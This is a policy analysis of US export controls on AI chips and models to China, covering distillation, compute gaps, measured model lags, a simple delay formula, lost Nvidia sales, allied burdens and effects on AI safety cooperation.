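The US government's first plan relied mostly on sharing information. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share intelligence with AI companies and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted the plan would frighten Chinese developers. Anthropic's September figures, most of which date from after the memo, support that doubt.

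An article in Just Security proposes using existing legal powers in stages of increasing severity. One such power is the Entity List. Listing a distiller would do little to block its access to Claude, because Anthropic already refuses to serve it, but it would make American chips harder for the distiller to buy. A listing would also conflict with the policy of selling chips under conditions, since BIS had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba by the end of May 2026. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign began that month.

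The United States could also impose financial sanctions under a law that took effect in January 2023 and targets foreign companies that steal significant American trade secrets. It is unclear whether an answer that a company sells to any paying customer counts as a trade secret. The American side could cite a 2020 federal appeals court ruling that collecting insurance quotes in bulk with a bot could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's hidden reasoning has a stronger claim to secrecy than its ordinary answers.

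Congress could go further and make unauthorised distillation unlawful. A Chinese company with no American assets could ignore a US court's judgment, so enforcement would still depend on sanctions or on restricting the company's access to chips or the US market. A broad ban would mostly bind people within reach of American courts, including academic researchers. Stanford researchers, for example, built the Alpaca dataset from GPT-3.5's answers in 2023, and many academic projects have since used the same method. A narrower law could punish using false identities and reselling access, which honest researchers don't need to do.

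Even with a narrow law, it would still be hard to tell researchers from distillers. Someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous behaviour may send thousands of similar questions, save every answer and study the reasoning closely, and detectors are designed to flag this same pattern. Developers could approve such researchers in advance, but they would then be choosing who can study their own models.

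## How much have the restrictions slowed Chinese AI?

In 2026 Chinese developers had far less compute than American ones, but their best models were only about half a year behind. Opponents of the controls usually stress how close the models are, and supporters stress the shortage of chips. Neither comparison covers how widely Chinese people and companies use AI, which is harder to measure and may matter more for the economy.

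### Compute

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, based on sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips to mainland customers through the end of 2025. Their share has fallen over time, but their stock of compute has almost certainly grown, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Renting computing power abroad adds roughly as much again. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, China has remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026. That equals about five per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The same report forecast 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but it came out a few weeks before the US limited such rentals.

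The gap is also large at single sites, which matter because the biggest training runs need many chips in one place. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate uses the visible cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the chips can use, then converts that to computing power using the efficiency of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The result depends on Epoch being right that the buildings contain Ascend 910B and 910C chips, since newer chips would provide more computing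 power from the same electricity.

Chinese chips had more than half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models, Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Two months later, Huawei put off selling its AI systems abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

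### The lag between models

Evaluators express the gap between American and Chinese models in time by finding the date when an American model first reached the level of the best current Chinese one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this. CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, a method from school testing. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability and each test has a certain difficulty, and it estimates both from all the scores together. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 91% of the tasks on which the other model has an even chance.

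CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

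Z.ai described GLM-5.2 much more favourably. It placed the model's coding ability between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of weeks. CAISI's results suggest why the two accounts differ so much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths contest | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
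| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models get nearly full marks on the maths test, so it can no longer separate them. CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test and keeps it private, so no developer could train for it. GLM-5.2 scores about half as much on that test as the best American models.

Reports that give the gap as a percentage have the same problem. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and a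 difference of 3% might take a few weeks or a year to make up, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

The case that China has caught up rests mainly on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company announced on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind.

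The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. Of the 35 results that Moonshot published, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none measured hacking or advanced maths. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an independent blogger's analysis, finds a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index that gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and agents, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index. The second estimate is rough because the blogger had to calculate K3's place on that index from preliminary results, but it fits the government tests better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests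 that distillation might explain why K3's abilities are so uneven.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese models | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All leading ones, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
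| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General ability, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in mid-2026. But this estimate compares released models, and American developers had stronger ones that the public could not use. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to selected organisations.

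The time a rival will need to reach the current frontier is a forecast, and it can be longer than the lag if the rival progresses more slowly than the leader did. Based on the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Mythos Preview's release, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

### Use across the economy

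Estimates of how many Chinese people use AI differ widely. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28% in the United States. China's official internet survey counted 602 million users that December, or about 43% of the population. Microsoft uses data from its own products and adjusts for the use it can't see, which is harder in China because most people there use Chinese apps on their phones. The official survey relies on people's own answers and may count anyone who has tried a chatbot.

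Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But revenue understates use in China because Chinese models are cheap and many companies run open-weight ones without paying the developer.

A chip shortage could easily limit the use of AI more than the quality of the best model. A developer trains a model once but needs compute for every answer, so a country can have a strong model and too few chips to offer it to everyone. Nobody has yet measured how much of any difference in use comes from export controls.

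### What Chinese developers report

Chinese executives have complained about access to chips for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

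An executive may blame chips to excuse a weak product or to ask the government for help. But Beijing wants companies to praise Chinese hardware, so admitting a shortage also carries some risk. Huawei, which sells chips, has made the opposite claim. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US curbs, but a year later the company could not meet demand in China.

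Chinese hardware can evidently do some training. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. If Meituan is right, large models can be trained without Nvidia chips. How much the restrictions slow China would still depend on how much longer the training took and how many such clusters China can build.

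The most specific evidence of delay comes from a Reuters story that The Business Times carried on 26 November 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said the new limits on rented compute could push the launch of the model, which has about 3 trillion weights, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

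These accounts are anonymous and partly forecasts. Moonshot's account also depends on a complete loss of access, but the November rule still allows small rentals and lets BIS license larger ones. The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it had been in force for only a week and existing operators have until 17 February to get a licence. The source partly blamed the delay on better defences against distillation, and big models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which has 750 billion weights and, by the company's account, performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion.

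If Moonshot's forecast came true, the effect could be large. A developer that takes twelve months for each step instead of six falls another six months behind every year. It might catch up a little by making each step bigger, but it would also learn from its users half as often.

### Did DeepSeek prove the controls useless?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed, because a small company with limited hardware had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, so the United States could not count on a monopoly of talent either.

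Epoch AI's data support part of this argument. xAI trained Grok 3 with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Yet Grok 3 scores only slightly higher on Epoch's index, at 138.7 compared with 136.5 for the March 2025 version of V3. Evidently a good team can make up for a large shortage of chips, partly because developers with more compute can waste a great deal of it.

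DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole than that a rule without the loophole would fail. The two-month figure for V3's training also excludes the compute that DeepSeek used for earlier experiments.

Having more chips is still an advantage when training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American developer could use them on a much larger cluster. The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 all took similar amounts of training compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 operations for R1, 4.8 × 10^24 for a large Qwen3 model, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about 15 times as much. The Chinese models improved considerably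 during the year although their training compute hardly grew, as one would expect if their developers had good ideas but too few chips.

DeepSeek was also probably further behind at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, when it released R1. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April, though the margins of error overlap.

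### Does the lag prove that they work?

Chinese models trailed American ones before the controls could have had any effect, which weakens the opposite argument, that they trail because of the controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule, and no Chinese developer had anything like it.

China's lag has not grown as the rules have tightened. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DW (2026) reports that China has gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind, partly by building open models on "good enough" technology. This does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese models might have drawn level or taken the lead without them,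 and nobody can observe what would have happened.

The main alternative explanation for Chinese AI companies having fewer chips is that they have less money. They earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the restrictions. This explanation has become weaker, though. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, which makes it much easier for the company to raise money. Huawei also doesn't have enough chips for all the customers who can pay for them, so supply is limiting their purchases.

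US restrictions account for only part of China's shortage of computing power. The Chinese government has added to it by discouraging or blocking purchases of Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to license.

Stockpiling, smuggling, rented chips and distillation have also reduced the lag, so the controls look weaker than they would if fully enforced. The restrictions still had some effect, since companies would hardly have paid smugglers extra for servers if they could have got enough good chips at home.

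Supporters of tight controls expect the effect to grow. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will worsen because demand is rising faster than Huawei can expand. It adds that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate that Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, since a hundredfold increase would give Huawei four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The prediction that the shortage will worsen is more plausible, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

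The November 2026 rule on rentals offers a better test of the restrictions' effect than the lag. It removes one source of compute on a known date, while Moonshot and Z.ai keep their staff, their methods and most of their money. If their releases slow down after February 2027 but ByteDance's don't, the rule will be the most likely cause, because ByteDance has more chips of its own. American developers are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, which will make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

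### A simple model of delay

A short calculation can show how a shortage of compute might turn into a delay. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that ability depends only on compute, that the leader has R times as much as the rival, and that both multiply their compute by g every year. The rival reaches the leader's present level when its own growth has made up the whole ratio, so

delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g),

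where ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenfold gap and fourfold growth, the delay is 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.66 years, which is 20 months. If methods borrowed from the leader make the rival's compute three times as productive, the effective gap is only 3.3-fold and the delay falls to about 10 months.

A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. The United States gained about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, and the five largest American owners hold about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies. The growth rate is less certain. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, but the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

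| Yearly growth in compute | Delay with a tenfold gap | Delay if borrowed methods offset a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 16 months |
| 3.3-fold | 23 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 10 months |

Slower growth makes the delay longer because the rival needs more time to close the same gap. Most of these delays are longer than the four to eight months that evaluators measured, probably because the formula ignores better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, each chip becomes about 2.8 times as productive every year, and fourfold growth in compute acts like 11-fold growth. The tenfold gap then means a delay of 11 months, or six with the borrowed methods. Six months is within the measured range, but this is weak support for the model because slightly different inputs would have given four months or nine.

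The formula calculates the delay from the whole gap in compute, but the controls caused only part of that gap. Suppose that without them the United States would still have had twice as much compute as China, because its companies are richer. At fourfold annual growth, and leaving out algorithms and borrowing, that twofold gap would mean a delay of six months, so the controls would account for 14 of the 20 months. If the gap without controls would have been fivefold, they would account for only six months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and much of the disagreement about how well they work is about its size.

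Controls may also slow the growth of the rival's compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold in a year and the rival's grows only 2.5-fold, a tenfold gap becomes 16-fold. The rival's compute is then 24 months behind the leader's, up from 20, and the lag keeps growing each year.

The model omits data, staff and luck. It also doesn't account for how a country uses its chips. Total compute is a poor guide to the size of a country's largest training run, since one government might concentrate its chips in a single project while another country's companies spread theirs over many. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

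The most important omission may be AI that speeds up AI research. If such an AI doubles the pace of research and the leader gets it six months before the rival, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace in those six months. The delay is still six months, but the difference in ability has doubled. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis of DeepSeek V4 suggests that the American lead may already be widening for this reason. If so, even a short delay could matter much more than it appears to in the table. Such AI could also shrink the lead if it mostly helps developers do without compute, or if the rival can download an open-weight model that is almost as good at research.

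### Falling costs and the time a control buys

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the think tank RAND, asks how long a control can keep a dangerous ability from spreading. In the report's framework, each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth having. The government has to stop all those it doesn't trust, so enforcement costs more each year. A control can fail even if nobody weakens the policy, because enforcement may eventually cost more than the government can sustain.

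Export controls and limits on cloud access make a capability more expensive for a rival to acquire, which delays the rival until the general fall in costs cancels the increase. Suppose the capability's cost halves every eight months. A control that doubles the cost then delays the rival by eight months, and one that multiplies it by ten causes a delay of about 27 months. Tightening the control so that it multiplies the cost by 20 adds only another eight months. If costs halved every four months, each delay would be half as long.

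Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checking a handful of chipmakers fits this description better than checking every customer of every data centre. Governments should use the time gained to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these could include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce long after the model is easy to get.

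The framework covers untrustworthy actors in general, but it fits a criminal group better than it fits China. Higher costs deter actors who think a capability is barely worth having. China's government and largest companies want frontier AI so much that they would probably not give up even if it cost ten times as much. Controls can still delay them and limit how many chips they have to run the AI once they get it.

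China will eventually be able to match any given American model, but by then American developers will have a newer one. A lasting control can therefore keep a rival some months behind for years, even though it delays each capability only for a limited time. That limit matters most for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as finding serious flaws in banking software, because a rival that has one is a threat even if the leader's model is better at it.

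## What side effects do the restrictions have?

Whatever delay the restrictions cause, they also have side effects. American companies lose customers, Chinese companies have more reason to buy from Huawei, and countries that have done nothing to help China face licence requirements. The lost sales can be seen in company accounts, but the other effects are harder to measure, and some would exist without the restrictions.

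### Lost sales

A sudden restriction can cost a company billions of dollars. According to Nvidia (2025), it had sold $4.6 billion of its H20 chips in the quarter before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of them, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed. It also expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

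There was little demand outside China for a deliberately slowed processor. Nvidia (2025) reported only about $650 million of unrestricted H20 sales in the next quarter.

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from companies based in China and Hong Kong, using accounts reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
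| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures also include other products, such as gaming chips, as well as equipment that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. Revenue doubled in the year after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, so Nvidia's Chinese business grew despite the controls of that period. The fall came later. If China had still provided 19% of revenue in the last year, Nvidia would have sold about $27 billion more there.

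US rules caused only part of that loss. Washington granted licences for the H20 in August 2025, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of the chips under them, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

The estimate of $27 billion also assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. In August 2025, Huang described an "everything sold out" market in which even the H100 and H200 were gone, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. When production is full, a chip for a Chinese customer means one fewer for somebody else, so Nvidia loses little by refusing the Chinese order. This doesn't apply to chips already made for China, like the H20, and it will stop being true if supply catches up with demand. But so far Nvidia has easily replaced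 the lost sales. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed chip sales to China made up 2% of that.

The restrictions do not appear to have left Nvidia short of money for research. The company spent about $18.6 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, up from $12.9 billion the year before. In one quarter later in 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

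The argument may be stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines, since China provided 39% of the main suppliers' revenue in 2024. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, puts the damage to the whole industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no calculation.

Some American companies gain from the restrictions. By holding back the strongest foreign competitors, the controls raise the value of American and allied companies and attract private investment to them. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government, make this argument in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay first published in Foreign Affairs. Chipmakers lose a market, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic face weaker rivals and compete with fewer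 buyers for scarce chips.

### Did the controls create China's drive for its own chips?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan, and a year later it made chips a priority of its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), US Senate testimony by a fellow of the Hudson Institute think tank, adds that China also came to dominate industries that never faced comparable US controls, including solar panels, batteries and drones.

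This shows that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but the controls may still have affected how quickly it did so. The third stage of the fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about as much as the first two combined. The second stage, in 2019, also followed a US restriction, the blacklisting of Huawei that May.

The bigger change was probably in who buys Chinese chips. A new chip needs customers who will put up with its faults, report them and write software for it. Few Chinese developers had a reason to take on that work while they could freely buy Nvidia's chips, but the restrictions gave them one. Investors noticed the change too. In August 2025 Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, became the country's most expensive stock after rising 15.7%, according to Fortune (2025). But Beijing was then telling companies to avoid Nvidia, so American policy was not the only cause.

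Feith replies that China is not succeeding with the most advanced AI chips, because the controls deny it time, machines and know-how. The controls give Chinese companies more reason to make good chips while making it harder for them to do so. The added incentive may be the stronger effect for etching machines, but the added difficulty clearly is for lithography.

The controls therefore sped up a policy that already existed. It is hard to tell by how much, because state funding, customer demand and access to machines all changed within a few years.

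### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

If shortages push Chinese companies towards Huawei, selling them American chips might keep them away from it. Huang argued this in May 2025, according to Fierce Sensors. He said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally".

He used "platform" to mean the software as well as the chip. Developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its processors, and moving a large program to Huawei's software takes months of work. If Chinese engineers keep using CUDA, the tools and models they publish will run best on Nvidia's chips. Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its products. The United States could also keep its leverage over countries that rely on its chips, since it could cut off their supply. Selling only older chips is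 meant to secure these benefits while American developers keep the best hardware.

The main weakness of this plan is that China can refuse to become dependent on American chips. Its government has discouraged purchases of the H20 and admitted only limited numbers of H200s, so Chinese companies could use American chips to fill a shortage while Huawei kept its customers. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet current demand, so an H200 sold in China today is more likely to add to the country's compute than to replace a Huawei chip. Sales could still discourage future investment in Chinese chipmaking if Chinese companies expected the supply of American chips to last.

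Chinese customers have little reason to expect a steady supply of Nvidia's chips. The US government has repeatedly changed its mind about which chips to allow, and Nvidia itself stopped shipping in November 2026. These customers will probably keep Huawei as a supplier even if they prefer Nvidia's chips.

The sales would leave China with more computing power in total unless they eventually prevented an equal amount of Chinese production. BIS approved about 879,000 chips in six months. By a rough calculation, if they were all H200s, they would provide almost as much computing power as two years' production of Huawei's main chip, the 910C, at the rate planned for 2026, since a 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP. Supporters could reply that over the next ten years the sales could shrink Huawei enough to prevent that much production.

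Feith, by contrast, argues that looser controls would support Chinese self-sufficiency, because American chips would help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud businesses. A group of security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration also opposed the H20 reversal, calling it "a strategic misstep" in a letter that Phenomenal World (2025) cites.

### Does the answer depend on superintelligence?

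The controls leave China short of chips now but may give it a stronger chip industry later. Whether they help the United States depends partly on when AI becomes decisive. As a hypothetical example, suppose China could make enough good chips by 2032 with the controls, but only by 2036 without them. If the decisive advance came in 2029, the controls would help the United States because China would still be short of chips. If it came in 2034, they would have backfired because China would no longer need American chips, whereas without the controls Washington could still have cut it off.

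The advance people usually have in mind is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI is heading there or will level off for a long time, whether a rival can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible futures. The table gives their view of export controls in the four where China is racing.

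| How far AI gets | Copying breakthroughs | Sullivan and Feldman on export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them as far as governments can enforce |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they can buy time |
| Powerful but limited AI | Hard | Still valuable, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere |
| Powerful but limited AI | Easy | Less benefit, and possible harm to American sales abroad |

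*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that AI scaling, the improvement of models by adding data and compute, seemed to have "hit a wall", and that progress would come from useful applications instead. If so, strict controls would cause American companies to lose the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers without securing a decisive lead.

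The claim about scaling was soon out of date. Within months, Anthropic had models so good at exploiting software flaws that it gave Mythos 5 only to selected defenders. Even if the claim had been right, the conclusion would not follow from Sullivan and Feldman's framework, because they think controls remain valuable without superintelligence when breakthroughs are hard to copy. The argument therefore depends just as much on how hard copying is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chinese developers have been matching American models in four to eight months, partly through distillation, but they can't quickly copy the data centres that run those models.

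Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of frontier developers expect scaling to keep working, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. They know the technology well, but they also need investors to believe in it.

China's refusal of better chips is just as ambiguous. Graylin and Rosenwasser take it as a sign that China is not in an all-out race, because a racing country would buy the best hardware it could get. But even a racing country might accept worse chips now to build up its own suppliers if it expected to lose access later.

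Sullivan and Feldman suggest that governments facing this uncertainty ask which policies they could reverse. A government that refuses to sell chips can allow sales next year, but it can't recall chips it has sold. This favours caution about sales. But refusing may also be hard to reverse, because if Chinese developers move all their software to Huawei, a later offer of Nvidia chips may not bring them back.

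### Licences, allies and substitutes

Controls on third countries are meant to stop diversion, but they also burden ordinary buyers. According to Stan, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, and its stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A Brazilian bank that wants its own AI servers now generally has to wait for its supplier to get a licence. An American cloud company in the same city can use the exemption for US-headquartered firms, so the bank may find it easier to rent servers from that company.

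Data centres that lose Chinese customers have a similar reason to look for American ones. A Malaysian operator that rents space to an American cloud company doesn't need licences for the chips, because the cloud company can import them under the exemption.

The burden of chip export controls tends to spread to more countries as smugglers change routes. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment noted that smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. It expected new controls in Southeast Asia to push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil to its list. Carnegie also warned that exports might stop by accident if officials had to make thousands of licensing decisions. The current list is much shorter than the Diffusion Rule's, which makes this less likely.

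The Diffusion Rule also showed that controls can offend friendly countries. India and Israel complained about being left out of the first tier, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Carnegie analysis argued that if Washington went further and restricted chip sales to its close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse new limits on chipmaking machines or even undo existing ones. In the worst case, the United States could lose the EUV ban.

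Foreign companies can also escape US jurisdiction by removing American parts from their products. In 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites as munitions, and a European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without controlled American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013. The MATCH Act's original rule on American content would give makers of chipmaking machines a similar incentive. They could replace some parts within a few years, but ASML would find it much harder to do without the light sources it makes in San Diego.

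Countries can also turn to other suppliers of models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments learned from the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 not to depend on American AI. Within days of the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

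Rio's developers must have started work before the order. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also have national models based on Qwen, and both began work before June. A free model that a government can adapt is attractive whatever Washington does, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend. These countries may still buy American hardware, since Qwen runs well on Nvidia chips.

### Efficient models and scientific ties

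Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that the restrictions may have forced China to build cheaper, open models and give them away. The claim about cheaper models is easy to believe, because a developer with few chips gains more from a method that halves the cost of training than a developer that can buy twice as many chips.

A shortage of chips can also be a reason to publish weights. A company without enough compute to serve millions of users can let them download the model and run it on their own machines. But Meta published weights when it had plenty of chips, and DeepSeek's founder has described openness as a matter of culture and a way to attract talented people. The restrictions may have made open-weight models more attractive to Chinese companies, but they are unlikely to be the only reason those companies publish weights.

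Export controls can affect research more directly when they cover people, as the June order did with Anthropic's foreign employees. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser. A lasting version of the order would therefore have kept many of the people who build American models from using them. Commerce lifted the restriction on Anthropic's employees after two weeks, so nobody knows how many would have left.

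Exchange between the two countries has also become harder for reasons other than chip controls. When they renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. According to The Decoder, China proposed in 2025 to stop its leading AI experts from travelling abroad. These measures come from the same rivalry, and lifting the chip controls would not necessarily end them.

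### Safety

The restrictions plausibly make an international agreement on AI safety harder to reach, since China has reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to hold it back. The Cairo Review essay goes further, claiming that US policy has blocked an international system for AI safety because no such system can work without China. That claim is too strong, since China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The two governments also held talks on AI in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

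The essay also warns that rivalry encourages secret development, so other governments can't tell how close the leaders are to a breakthrough. Restrictions can add to this problem. Huawei, unlike a licensed seller, doesn't have to tell BIS who will use its chips, and a developer that trains on smuggled chips has a reason not to publish what hardware it used. Open-weight models partly make up for this because anyone can test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But outsiders can't test models that a company or an army keeps to itself.

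Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead makes AI safer. Sullivan and Feldman think that if no rival were close to superintelligence, the United States could slow its own development to let safety work keep up.

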